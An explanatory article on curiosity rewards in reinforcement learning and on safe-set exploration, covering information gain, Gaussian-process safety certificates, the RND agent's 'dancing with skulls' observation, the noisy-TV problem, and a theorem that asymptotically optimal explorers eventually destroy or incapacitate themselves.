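# Bounding curiosity in artificial agents with safe-set exploration

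## Curiosity rewards and safe sets

Safe-set exploration is a family of machine-learning methods that let an artificial agent experiment only where evidence already rules out harm with high probability. The permitted region grows as results come in. The best-known method is SafeOpt, which tunes a system without trying settings that the evidence does not yet show to be safe. These methods are especially relevant to curious agents, which are rewarded for finding something new or for learning something. Such rewards steer an agent toward whatever it knows least about, which is also where it has the least evidence about danger.

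Most research on curious agents belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the setting as a loop. At each step the agent takes an action based on its current state, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The state might be the picture on the screen and the action a button press in a video game, or joint angles and motor torques in a robot arm. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

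At the start the agent does not know which actions earn rewards, and it can find out only by trying them. It must therefore balance exploitation, which means repeating what has worked, against exploration, which means trying something else in case it works better. The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. This is adequate when rewards are frequent but fails when they are rare, because the agent then has no sign of whether it is getting closer to one. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested agents on simulated tasks of this sort, including one in which a car earns a single point for escaping a valley and nothing before that. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never reached the goal.

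### Intrinsic rewards

An intrinsic reward is a reward that the agent computes for itself, for example for novelty or learning, in addition to the reward for its task. The term comes from psychology. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, take it from Ryan and Deci, who used it for doing something "for its inherent satisfactions", and they single out as its defining feature that it does not depend on any particular goal. The task reward is then the extrinsic one. According to Aubret and colleagues, most systems simply add the two with weights:

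total reward = α × intrinsic reward + β × extrinsic reward

Setting β to zero gives an agent that only explores. Choosing what the intrinsic reward should measure is harder, and researchers have settled on several measures that lead agents to behave differently.

**Prediction error.** The agent keeps a model that predicts the next state from the present state and the chosen action. It acts, compares the outcome with the prediction, and collects a reward proportional to the mistake. In the version of Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, the reward is

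(η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next state, φ(s′) is a compressed description of it, φ̂(s′) is the description that the model predicted, and η sets the scale. As the model improves in some part of the environment, the reward there dries up and the agent moves on.

Some things never become predictable, though. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict every leaf correctly, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching. A television showing white noise has the same effect. To avoid this, Pathak and colleagues learn the description φ by training a network to predict, from two successive states, which action the agent took between them. Information about the leaves does not help with this prediction, so training does not push the network to encode it, and errors about leaves drop out of the reward. This method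 deals with background randomness but, as Aubret and colleagues point out, is less effective against randomness caused by the agent's own actions.

**Novelty.** Here the agent counts how often it has visited each state and earns more for the rare ones, typically in proportion to

1 / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. The square root has a statistical basis: the error bars on an average shrink at that same rate as observations accumulate. Counting works in a small environment and breaks down in a large one, where nearly every state is new. Houthooft and colleagues give the arithmetic for a simulated walking robot whose states and actions take 26 numbers to describe. Cutting each number into only ten bins would require a table with 10²⁶ entries.

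Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got around this with a pseudo-count. They fit a model that assigns a probability to every possible state. Let ρ be the probability of a state before the agent sees it once more, and ρ′ the probability just after. The pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting hardly changes the probability, the denominator is tiny and the pseudo-count is large, which means the agent has in effect visited that state, or many like it, before. A large jump in probability gives a small pseudo-count and indicates that the state is new. The formula gives the ordinary count when the model is a plain table of visits. Bellemare and colleagues tested a bonus of this kind on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very few rewards, where most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within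 50 million frames, their agent was regularly getting through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

**Expected information gain.** An agent can also hold a probability distribution over many possible models of its environment instead of committing to one. Each observation then shifts that distribution, and the information gain is the size of the shift:

D( p(θ | h, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) )

θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, h for everything observed so far, and a for the action that led to s′. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old, averaged over the new beliefs. It is zero if the observation leaves the beliefs unchanged. The agent does not know what it will see before it acts, so it can only calculate the average gain across the outcomes it considers possible. That average equals the expected fall in entropy, which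 measures how spread out the beliefs are.

Houthooft and colleagues add information gain to the task reward with an adjustable weight. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for most realistic models, so they approximate it with a neural network that holds a probability distribution over each of its weights. Bellemare and colleagues show that information gain and novelty are closely related. When the agent's model describes which states occur, the information gain from seeing a state is at most 1/√N̂, so a novelty bonus of 1/√N̂ pushes the agent to explore at least as much as an information-gain bonus would.

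### Ignorance and noise

The trouble with the leaves and the television comes from confusing two sources of surprise. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, while noise is randomness in the world that no amount of data removes. For example, an observer might have one coin known to be fair and another that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Before the first toss, the observer is equally unsure how each coin will land. One toss of the second coin shows which kind it is and makes every later toss of it predictable, but the fair coin stays unpredictable even after a thousand tosses.

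Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, put this in an equation. They measure surprise by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. (For a model with bell-shaped errors of fixed width, surprisal is the squared prediction error up to a scale and a constant.) They prove that

expected surprisal = expected information gain + entropy of the noise

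The last term does not shrink as the agent learns, so an agent rewarded for surprisal ends up seeking out noise once it has learned what there is to learn, and often well before.

In an experiment by Elmoznino and colleagues, an agent had to learn an unknown surface by choosing points at which to measure it. The measurement noise followed a checkerboard of low-noise and high-noise tiles. The layout never changed, so a good policy would learn to measure on the low-noise tiles, and policies rewarded for improving the model's predictions did so. The policy rewarded for surprisal favoured the high-noise tiles and learned less about the surface than a policy choosing points at random. Its score fell during training while its reward rose. In a noiseless version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the surprisal policy did nearly as well as possible, but it did worse than random play when one colour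 scrambled the feedback.

Information gain is therefore the better-founded measure of curiosity. It also shows the safety problem most clearly, because an agent that maximises it is not mistaken about what is worth learning.

### Choosing the experiment that teaches most

Statisticians used the same quantity long before anyone built a curious agent. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the idea to 1956, when Dennis Lindley used information theory to compare experiments whose only purpose is knowledge. His idea grew into the field of Bayesian experimental design. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The experimenter writes down prior beliefs p(θ) about the unknown quantity and a model p(y | θ, ξ) of which outcomes y would follow from each design ξ. A design is anything under the experimenter's control, such as a dose, a temperature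 or the wording of a question. For each design, the experimenter simulates outcomes, updates the prior beliefs on each outcome separately, and averages the information gained. The experimenter then chooses the design with the highest average.

One way to write the expected information gain of a design is

EIG(ξ) = average of [ log p(y | θ, ξ) − log p(y | ξ) ]

with the average running over θ and y together. The expression is large when the outcome is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew θ. The trick coin fits that description and the fair coin does not. In the adaptive form of the method the experimenter repeats the whole calculation after each result, starting from the updated beliefs, which is very nearly what an agent with an information-gain reward does at every step. Rainforth and colleagues call this criterion the most commonly used one and typically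 the best-performing, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) likewise notes its wide adoption.

Rainforth and colleagues concede that when the model poorly describes how outcomes arise, the calculation leads to poor designs, and a rougher rule of thumb can do better. The formula also has no term for what the experiment might do to the thing under study. The general framework allows a designer to maximise some other measure of usefulness, including one that penalises damage, but the designer then needs beliefs about damage and a method for acting on them when they are vague.

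### Gaussian processes

To account for both information and danger, an agent needs a model that gives a prediction and a reliable margin of error for every option. The usual choice in safe exploration is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Broderick's (2026) tutorial repeats the formal definition from the standard textbook, Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), in which a Gaussian process is a set of random quantities such that every finite selection from it follows a joint Gaussian distribution. For any finite set of inputs, the model returns a bell curve for the function's value at each input, along with the correlations between those values.

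Those correlations come from the kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two inputs go together. A common one is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = v × exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² )

The prior variance v sets how far the function tends to vary from its average, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates that when the length scale is short, a reading provides little information about inputs even a short distance away, and uncertainty rises steeply on either side of it.

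Readings turn the prior into a posterior. *Gaussian process regression* is the name for this step, and in general it takes some matrix algebra, but with a single reading y at input x₁ it needs only a line each for the mean and the variance. Assume a prior average of zero and measurement noise with variance σ². Then

mean at x = k(x, x₁) × y / ( k(x₁, x₁) + σ² )

variance at x = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / ( k(x₁, x₁) + σ² )

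The mean is the reading, scaled down more when x correlates more weakly with x₁. The variance is its prior value minus an amount that is large near x₁ and negligible far from it. This variance is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that predicting what an instrument would show at x also requires adding the noise variance σ². More readings do not reduce σ².

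A Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the readings were taken, not on their values, because the reading y appears in the formula for the mean but not the variance.

### One reading and two candidate experiments

In a simple example, a machine has one dial, and the unknown function is the machine's safety margin at each setting. The margin must not fall below the safety threshold of 0. The model has a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 and prior variance 1, and a noise variance of 0.01. An operator has taken one reading, 1.5 at setting 0. A setting counts as safe if the model's mean minus two standard deviations is above the threshold.

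For the value of a further reading there is a convenient formula. Schaul, Sun and colleagues, in *Curiosity-Driven Optimization*, show that under a Gaussian process the expected information gain at an input is

½ × ln( (variance + σ²) / σ² )

The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Substituting the numbers gives the following.

| Dial setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower limit | Expected information gain (nats) |
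|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.99 | −1.78 | 2.30 |

At 0.5, the lower limit is about 0.35, which is above the threshold, so there is enough evidence to certify that setting as safe. A reading there would yield about 1.59 nats. At 2, the lower limit is about −1.78, so there isn't enough evidence to certify the setting, but a reading there would be more informative. It would yield about 2.30 nats, close to the maximum of 2.31 that this model allows for a setting with no relevant data.

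An uncertain setting is not necessarily unsafe, and the range at 2 runs up to about 2.18. But the model puts the chance that the margin there is below zero at roughly 42 percent, against 0.3 percent at 0.5. An agent choosing by information gain alone would take the 42 percent chance every time, even though it isn't seeking danger. If the first reading had been −1.5 instead, a sign of serious trouble near setting 0, every mean in the table would change sign, but the last column would stay the same because it depends only on the variance. Schaul and colleagues built their curiosity-based method for problems such as helicopter design, where each evaluation is expensive, and warned that it might do harm in problems where every bad trial counts against the result.

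The certificate at 0.5 also deserves some suspicion because it depends partly on the data and partly on the length scale, which is the operator's assumption about how fast the machine's behaviour can change. If the operator had set the length scale to 0.3, the same reading would give a lower limit of about −1.57 at 0.5, and the evidence would not certify anything that far out.

The approach still allows exploration, because permitted readings can enlarge the certified region. After the first reading, the certified settings run from about −0.66 to 0.66. Suppose the operator now measures at 0.5 and gets 1.31, the value the model predicted. The means stay the same, the uncertainty nearby shrinks, and the certified region extends on the right to about 1.1. Setting 1, which failed before with a lower limit of −0.69, now passes with a lower limit of 0.22.

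### Two ways to restrain the drive

One way to restrain a curious agent is to limit where it may act. The agent still chooses the most informative experiment, but only from those that pass the safety test. After one reading, it would choose the dial setting at the edge of the certified region, near 0.66, and gain about 1.80 nats. Setting 2 would yield another half nat, but it lies outside that region.

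The other way is to reduce the weight of curiosity in the total reward. Suppose the safety margin is also the task reward, and the agent adds its expected information gain times a weight. Between settings 0.5 and 2, it picks 0.5 if the weight is below about 1.56 and 2 if the weight is above that. A weight therefore rules out no action, because the agent will still take an unsafe one if the weighted information gain exceeds the task reward it gives up. When the task reward is the same everywhere the agent has looked, as in the sparse-reward tasks for which people add curiosity, even a very small weight makes it pick setting 2. Unlike a limit on where the agent can act, however, a weight requires neither a safety test nor a prior model of harm.

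Someone also has to give the agent a safe seed, which is the set of actions, states or policies known to be safe before exploration begins. Without one, the agent could not try any setting on the dial, because before any reading the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 at every setting, which puts the lower limit at −2 everywhere. The seed on the dial was setting 0, which the operator had to trust before taking the first measurement. The safe set consists of the actions, states or policies that current evidence shows to be safe with high probability.

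After each reading, the operator can turn the dial to any other setting, but an agent moving through an environment may take an action it cannot reverse. A trap is a state, or group of states, from which the agent cannot return to the rest of its environment. An ergodic environment has no traps, because the agent can reach every state from every other and so can undo every mistake. A video game that restarts after each lost life is close to ergodic. A staircase is not ergodic for a wheeled robot, which can roll down one shallow step undamaged and still be unable to get back up.

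## A game-playing agent that returns to danger

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player steers an explorer through rooms of ladders, ropes and locked doors, past skulls and laser gates that kill on contact. Rewards lie hundreds of steps apart, so the game became a standard test for curious agents. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) set a record on this game for agents that learn without human demonstrations. They also noticed that once their agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it kept going back to things that could kill it.

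### Two networks and an imitation error

Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty with two neural networks. Both take the current screen as input and return a list of numbers. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change, so its output has no particular meaning. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output by training on the screens the agent has seen. The novelty reward for a screen x is the squared difference between the two outputs:

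‖ f̂(x) − f(x) ‖²

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a small error indicates a familiar screen and a large one indicates a new screen.

Suppose the target maps a screen in some room to (0.8, −0.3) and the untrained predictor returns (0.1, 0.2). The reward is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. After many visits to that room, the predictor returns (0.7, −0.2) and the reward drops to 0.02. A room the agent has never entered still gives a high reward, because the predictor has not been trained on it.

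Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the digit's share of the mixture grew. In this test, ordinary training did not generalise far enough for the predictor to copy the target on every possible input. A predictor good enough to do that would make the reward vanish everywhere, even on inputs the agent had never seen.

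As the predictor improves, the raw errors shrink. To keep the reward on a steady scale, the method divides it by a running estimate of how much the agent's accumulated novelty rewards vary.

### Scores in 2018 and since

Most training runs lasted about two billion frames. The table gives average final scores on four of the six games tested. The second column is for the same learning algorithm without a novelty reward, and the third is for an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen.

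| Game | RND | No novelty reward | Next-screen error | Best earlier result | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Even agents rewarded only for novelty, not for game points, consistently found more than half the rooms.

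Researchers still use the game, and results now depend heavily on whether the agent is allowed to rewind it. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of the game in parallel with random actions. At intervals they pick the copy with the most points, breaking ties by the RND error, and use its saved state to restart every copy that has lost a life. A second stage turns the successful sequences into a policy that plays without rewinding. Among methods that use no game-specific knowledge, this gave by far the best results to date on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Venture*. Death barely sets back such a search because the program discards the failed copy and continues from a saved state, but few physical systems can be reset this way.

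Progress has been slower without rewinding. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained an agent on a single continuous stream of play. It beat the other agents they compared on *Montezuma's Revenge* but did not exceed the human reference score. The agent learns reusable skills, and two skills from the first room also got it past skulls in rooms it had never seen.

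### The skull and the laser gates

Burda and colleagues report the behaviour in a passage headed "dancing with skulls". Once the RND agent had all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

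They tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and so make up a small part of the agent's past experience compared with safer ones. The predictor would then have had little practice on them, so its error would stay high. If this is right, the reward is working as designed. It is higher for states with little data, and one reason a state may have little data is that agents tend not to survive long there.

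A plot of the reward over one episode fits this account. Burda and colleagues label four of its spikes as lost lives and eight as narrow escapes from an enemy. Other spikes mark harmless events, such as picking up an object.

The observation shows that a novelty reward can produce this behaviour in a trained agent, in more than one game. It includes no rate, no count of deaths, and no comparison with how often an agent without the novelty reward approaches a skull. The explanation is also untested, and there are others. For example, a skull moves, so a room with one produces more distinct screens than an empty corridor does. Putting a harmless moving object in the same room would help to distinguish these two explanations.

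It is also unclear why the agent settles into jumping over the skull, since every jump trains the predictor on skull screens and the novelty should wear off there as it does elsewhere. The rescaling step may explain why the behavior persists. Once the whole game has become familiar, dividing by a shrinking spread magnifies whatever differences remain, so the least familiar places still earn the largest bonus. More generally, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus can keep an agent away from the best policy for its task.

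The same signal can be used as a warning, since the RND error doesn't determine whether a designer should add it or subtract it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) turns the error into a penalty that keeps a language model's outputs close to familiar ones.

### What a death costs a curious agent

A curious agent's incentive to avoid dying depends on whether the designer stops its sum of future rewards when the game ends or lets it run on into the next game.

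Write V(here) for the novelty the agent expects from its present position onward, and V(start) for what it expects from the opening screen. If the sum stops at game over, dying costs the whole of V(here). Since a squared error is never negative, this acts as a bonus for staying alive. If the sum runs on, dying costs only

V(here) − V(start)

For example, suppose the agent gives each step's reward 0.99 times the weight of the one before, as Burda and colleagues did for novelty in their main comparisons. A place that gives a reward of 0.05 per step indefinitely then has a value of 5. Suppose the familiar rooms near the start give 0.01 per step, and the agent needs 200 steps to get back to the frontier. V(start) is then about 1.5, so the agent loses about 3.5 by dying instead of 5. If the way back takes only 50 steps, it loses about 1.6. The closer the agent restarts to whatever interests it,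 the less it loses by dying.

Burda and colleagues let the novelty sum continue past a game over. They give the example of a player, Alice, who tries a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If her future were worth exactly zero after a game over, she might be too cautious to try, even though she would lose only the time spent replaying the opening. In their experiments without game points, agents whose novelty sum continued explored more rooms than agents whose sum stopped at a game over, and one run reached 21. With game points added, they still explored more rooms, but the two groups had similar scores.

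For game points, the sum did stop at game over, because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and collect it again. The agent therefore learned two value estimates, one for points and one for novelty, and added them. This may help explain when the skull routine appeared. An agent that expects no more points loses none by dying, and dying lowers its novelty estimate only because it has to travel back.

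But a continuing novelty sum can also teach an agent to stay alive. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments on curiosity alone, with no points and no signal that a game had ended. They describe death as "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". Death usually was boring, because it returned the agent to an opening it had seen many times and could predict well, and in practice the agents avoided it. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern, and losing the last life brings back the uniform wall.

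The two findings are compatible. An agent that gets little reward from the opening screen and more from rare states has reason to get close to the skull and survive, as it does when it jumps over it. The researchers observed both this routine and the avoidance of death, but they give no death rates for the latter. The agent also has reason to avoid death only if dying sends it back to a familiar screen. Even then, it avoids only harm that interrupts its supply of novelty. Breaking something valuable without ending the game would carry no penalty, and might be rewarded if the result were new.

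### The noisy television

Prediction-error agents are drawn to static and other randomness, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this problem emerged soon after the first curious agents of 1991, and the first proposed remedy was to reward only errors that shrink over time.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the television problem in a virtual maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the last. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, but one with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the reward. One of the two curiosity rewards they tested used the filter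 of Pathak and colleagues, which helps little when the agent's own actions change the channel.

*Montezuma's Revenge* contains its own noisy TV. The test version of the game sometimes repeats the previous button press at random, so an agent at the edge of a room cannot know whether one more step will take it into the next room. The agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen spent its time going back and forth between two rooms, and scored 400.

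RND avoids this because its predictor only has to match a fixed function of the current screen, which always has a definite output, rather than predict what will happen next. Random screens can still mislead it, since the predictor has not been trained on fresh static. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested several novelty rewards on a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and returned random readings. Over five runs, the RND agent's coverage of the possible positions and speeds fell from 45.5 percent to 28.0 percent when they added this action. Coverage under the filtered prediction-error reward fell from 90.9 percent to 12.8 percent.

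The remedy that Hou and colleagues propose is close to information gain. A second model estimates how large the prediction error was before the latest round of training, and the reward is the improvement:

reward = expected log error before the update − log error now

Static is as unpredictable after training as before, so the reward for it is roughly zero. Under simplifying assumptions, including bell-shaped noise, the reward is provably zero exactly when the information gain is zero. With this reward, the car's coverage fell only from 76.5 to 67.0 percent.

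Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a sharper result for an imaginary machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. The agent first makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display of random digits and colours, and keeping the display. An agent that maximises surprise keeps the display at any discount rate, as does one that maximises a count-based novelty bonus over any horizon of at least 64 steps. An agent that maximises discounted information gain inspects the machine. Without discounting, every policy gains the same two bits in the long run, so the agent has no reason to prefer inspection. The proofs also concern perfect maximisers, while real agents only approximate information gain.

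An agent that isn't distracted by static can still be unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes a "curse of curiosity", in which an agent spends its lifetime gathering irrelevant facts. It quotes an old illustration of the cause, in which losing all one's money and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, so learning of either conveys the same amount of information. An agent can learn both how a skull moves and what happens when it touches one, so a reward for information gain encourages it to learn both. The knowledge-seeking agents studied in theory have information gain as their only reward.

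### Measured harm

Most recent work on novelty rewards does not measure harm. Hou and colleagues and Lintunen and Machado, for example, judge their agents by points and by how much ground they cover. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) studies exploration next to a hazard, in small grid worlds where stepping into lava ends the game. Its agent has no novelty reward, so the evidence is indirect. The researchers started with an existing filter that replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. They found that it also blocked many safe actions, which could leave the agent stuck in a safe area and unable to reach the goal. Their version applies the filter only in states that resemble earlier dangerous ones.

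In an older experiment, reported in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Huang, Zambelli and colleagues put a simulated five-fingered robot hand next to a block and rewarded it only for outcomes that its own model of the world predicted poorly. The largest sudden increase in fingertip force in each trial was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. Subtracting a penalty for hard impacts from the reward lowered that range to between 0 and 5 newtons. The "fragile" block in another of their tests broke at 3 newtons, so even with the penalty, some impacts could have broken it.

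These figures show that a curious agent can be rough, but not how much of the roughness comes from curiosity. Huang and colleagues also ran a randomly moving agent on a real robot hand, and it often struck the block with more than 5 newtons of force, as a curiosity-driven agent did. In the simulated block-pressing task, agents with the penalty but no curiosity learned to avoid touching anything. Agents did best when they were rewarded for surprise about the penalty itself, with a bonus that faded out as impacts grew more forceful. Huang and colleagues added the fading because a plain surprise bonus would have made a violent impact worthwhile whenever its outcome was hard enough to predict.

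## A theorem on agents that try everything

The experiments with games and robot hands show how particular agents behave in particular environments. Theorists have also studied idealised agents that must cope with any environment a computer could simulate. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) considered an agent that explores enough to guarantee that it will eventually act optimally in every one of these environments. They proved that, with probability 1, such an agent will either destroy itself or lose all ability to do so, unless its actual environment offers a way to secure nearly maximal reward forever.

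### Agents rewarded only for knowledge

In this setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an environment is any computable rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the full history. Situations need not repeat, and the environment never restarts. The agent treats every such rule as a hypothesis and gives simpler rules more prior weight, about 2⁻ᴷ for a rule whose shortest program is K bits long. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule. Hutter proposed the best-known agent of this kind, AIXI, which picks the actions with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. AIXI is a mathematical ideal, since no program can calculate those beliefs exactly.

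In 2011 Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, removed the external reward. The resulting agent needs no teacher, and its only goal is to explore its world completely. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe two versions. The entropy-seeking agent chooses the policy π that maximises

V(π) = Σₑ ξ(e) × log₂( 1 / ξ(e) )

Here e runs over the sequences of observations that might follow, up to the end of the agent's lifetime. ξ(e) is the probability of e under π, averaged over all the environments the agent considers possible. The value is high when the agent cannot predict what it will observe. In a deterministic environment, the value is a good measure of what the agent has left to learn, because every failed prediction comes from ignorance. In a random environment, noise also raises the value and so distracts the agent.

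Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced an information-seeking agent that does not count noise as information. In slightly simplified notation, its value function is

V(π) = Σᵥ w(ν) × Σₑ ν(e) × log₂( ν(e) / ξ(e) )

where ν runs over the possible environments, w(ν) is the agent's current probability for ν, and ν(e) is the probability of e if ν is the true one. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what ν predicts and what the agent predicts. The whole expression is the expected information gain over the agent's remaining lifetime.

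The entropy-seeking agent values a first toss of either the fair coin or the trick coin from earlier at 1 bit. The information-seeking agent also values a first toss of the trick coin at 1 bit, because each hypothesis gives probability 1 to an outcome that has probability 1/2 under the average. It values a toss of the fair coin at 0 bits, because every hypothesis agrees with the average.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) points out that these agents differ from a reward-maximising Bayesian agent only in what they maximise. Leike and Hutter explain that a reward-maximiser with these beliefs learns the value of its own policy but not, in general, the results of actions it does not take. The information-seeking agent, however, learns to predict those results too.

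Orseau and colleagues also show that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This is probably because its value function adds up the information it expects to gain over future steps. Suppose pulling a lever would teach the agent 3 bits and then shut it in an empty room, while walking down a corridor would teach it 1 bit on each of the next ten steps. Over those ten steps, the agent would learn 10 bits in the corridor and only 3 from the lever. But the agent can make this comparison only for traps it already has reason to expect, and its value function does not count damage that does not reduce how much the agent can learn.

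### Guarantees of eventual optimality

Most agents have a task and explore to get more reward. AIXI does not explore enough to guarantee finding the best policy. Lattimore and Hutter therefore defined two standards that an agent could meet if it explored more. Both use the value V^π(h), the expected discounted reward of policy π after history h, scaled so that maximal reward at every future step gives 1. V*(h) is the highest value any policy could have after h.

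An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all the steps so far tends to zero. Suppose one slot machine pays out two times in three and another one time in three. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the worse machine must tend to zero. A weakly optimal agent may still spend whole stretches on the worse machine, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time.

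Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

The standards are otherwise hard to meet, and occasional random actions are not enough. Suppose an agent acts at random at step t with probability 1/t, and some feature of the environment can be tested only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of a random action at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Because this sum is finite, the agent will almost surely test the feature only a finite number of times, and perhaps never.

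The agents known to meet these standards explore more deliberately. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random from its beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. BayesExp maximises reward until the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, and then follows an information-seeking policy for a while. Both agents are weakly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, the first agent to meet the strong standard in all computable environments. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length and gives each a probability proportional to its expected information gain, up to a cap.

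### The proof

The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, whatever the agent does. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 on every second step gives a value of only about 0.5. The assumption excludes environments where the agent could secure nearly maximal reward permanently, because it could then stop exploring without losing reward.

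Suppose a robot keeps passing a switch, and each press has at least some fixed chance ε of destroying the robot. The robot has pressed the switch a few times and survived. Could it decide never to press the switch again?

Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the next press and pays maximal reward forever afterwards. A computer that can simulate the true environment can also simulate this one, so the guarantee must hold there too. If the robot never presses the switch again, it observes and does the same things in both environments, so by the No Heaven assumption its value stays bounded away from 1. But in the second environment the best policy has a value of 1 whenever the robot is at the switch, because a single press would bring maximal reward forever. The gap between the robot's value and the best value never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. So the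 robot must press the switch again. The same argument applies after every press, so the robot presses the switch infinitely often.

The argument extends to longer plans by induction. If the robot carries out all but the last step of a plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one action away from an imagined payoff, so it must take that action infinitely often too. Cohen and colleagues call the result the Try Everything lemma. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring will infinitely often carry out every computable plan, for any number of steps.

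The rest is arithmetic. The chance of surviving N separate tries is at most

(1 − ε)ᴺ

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 37 percent after 1,000 tries and about 0.005 percent after 10,000. It approaches zero as N grows.

The agent doesn't have to consider the imagined payoff likely. That environment matters only because the guarantee covers it.

The agent can escape destruction only if it stops encountering opportunities for it. Formally, an opportunity is a recognisable situation in which some fixed plan of k steps would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it permanently runs out of such situations. They concede that the word would not suit a chess program, which never had any way to destroy itself. But an advanced agent in the physical world would have to lose most of what it can do to lose every such opportunity. They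 note that even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-destruction, as mental hospitals know.

The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. Either the agent is destroyed, or the share of time in which it could be destroyed approaches zero.

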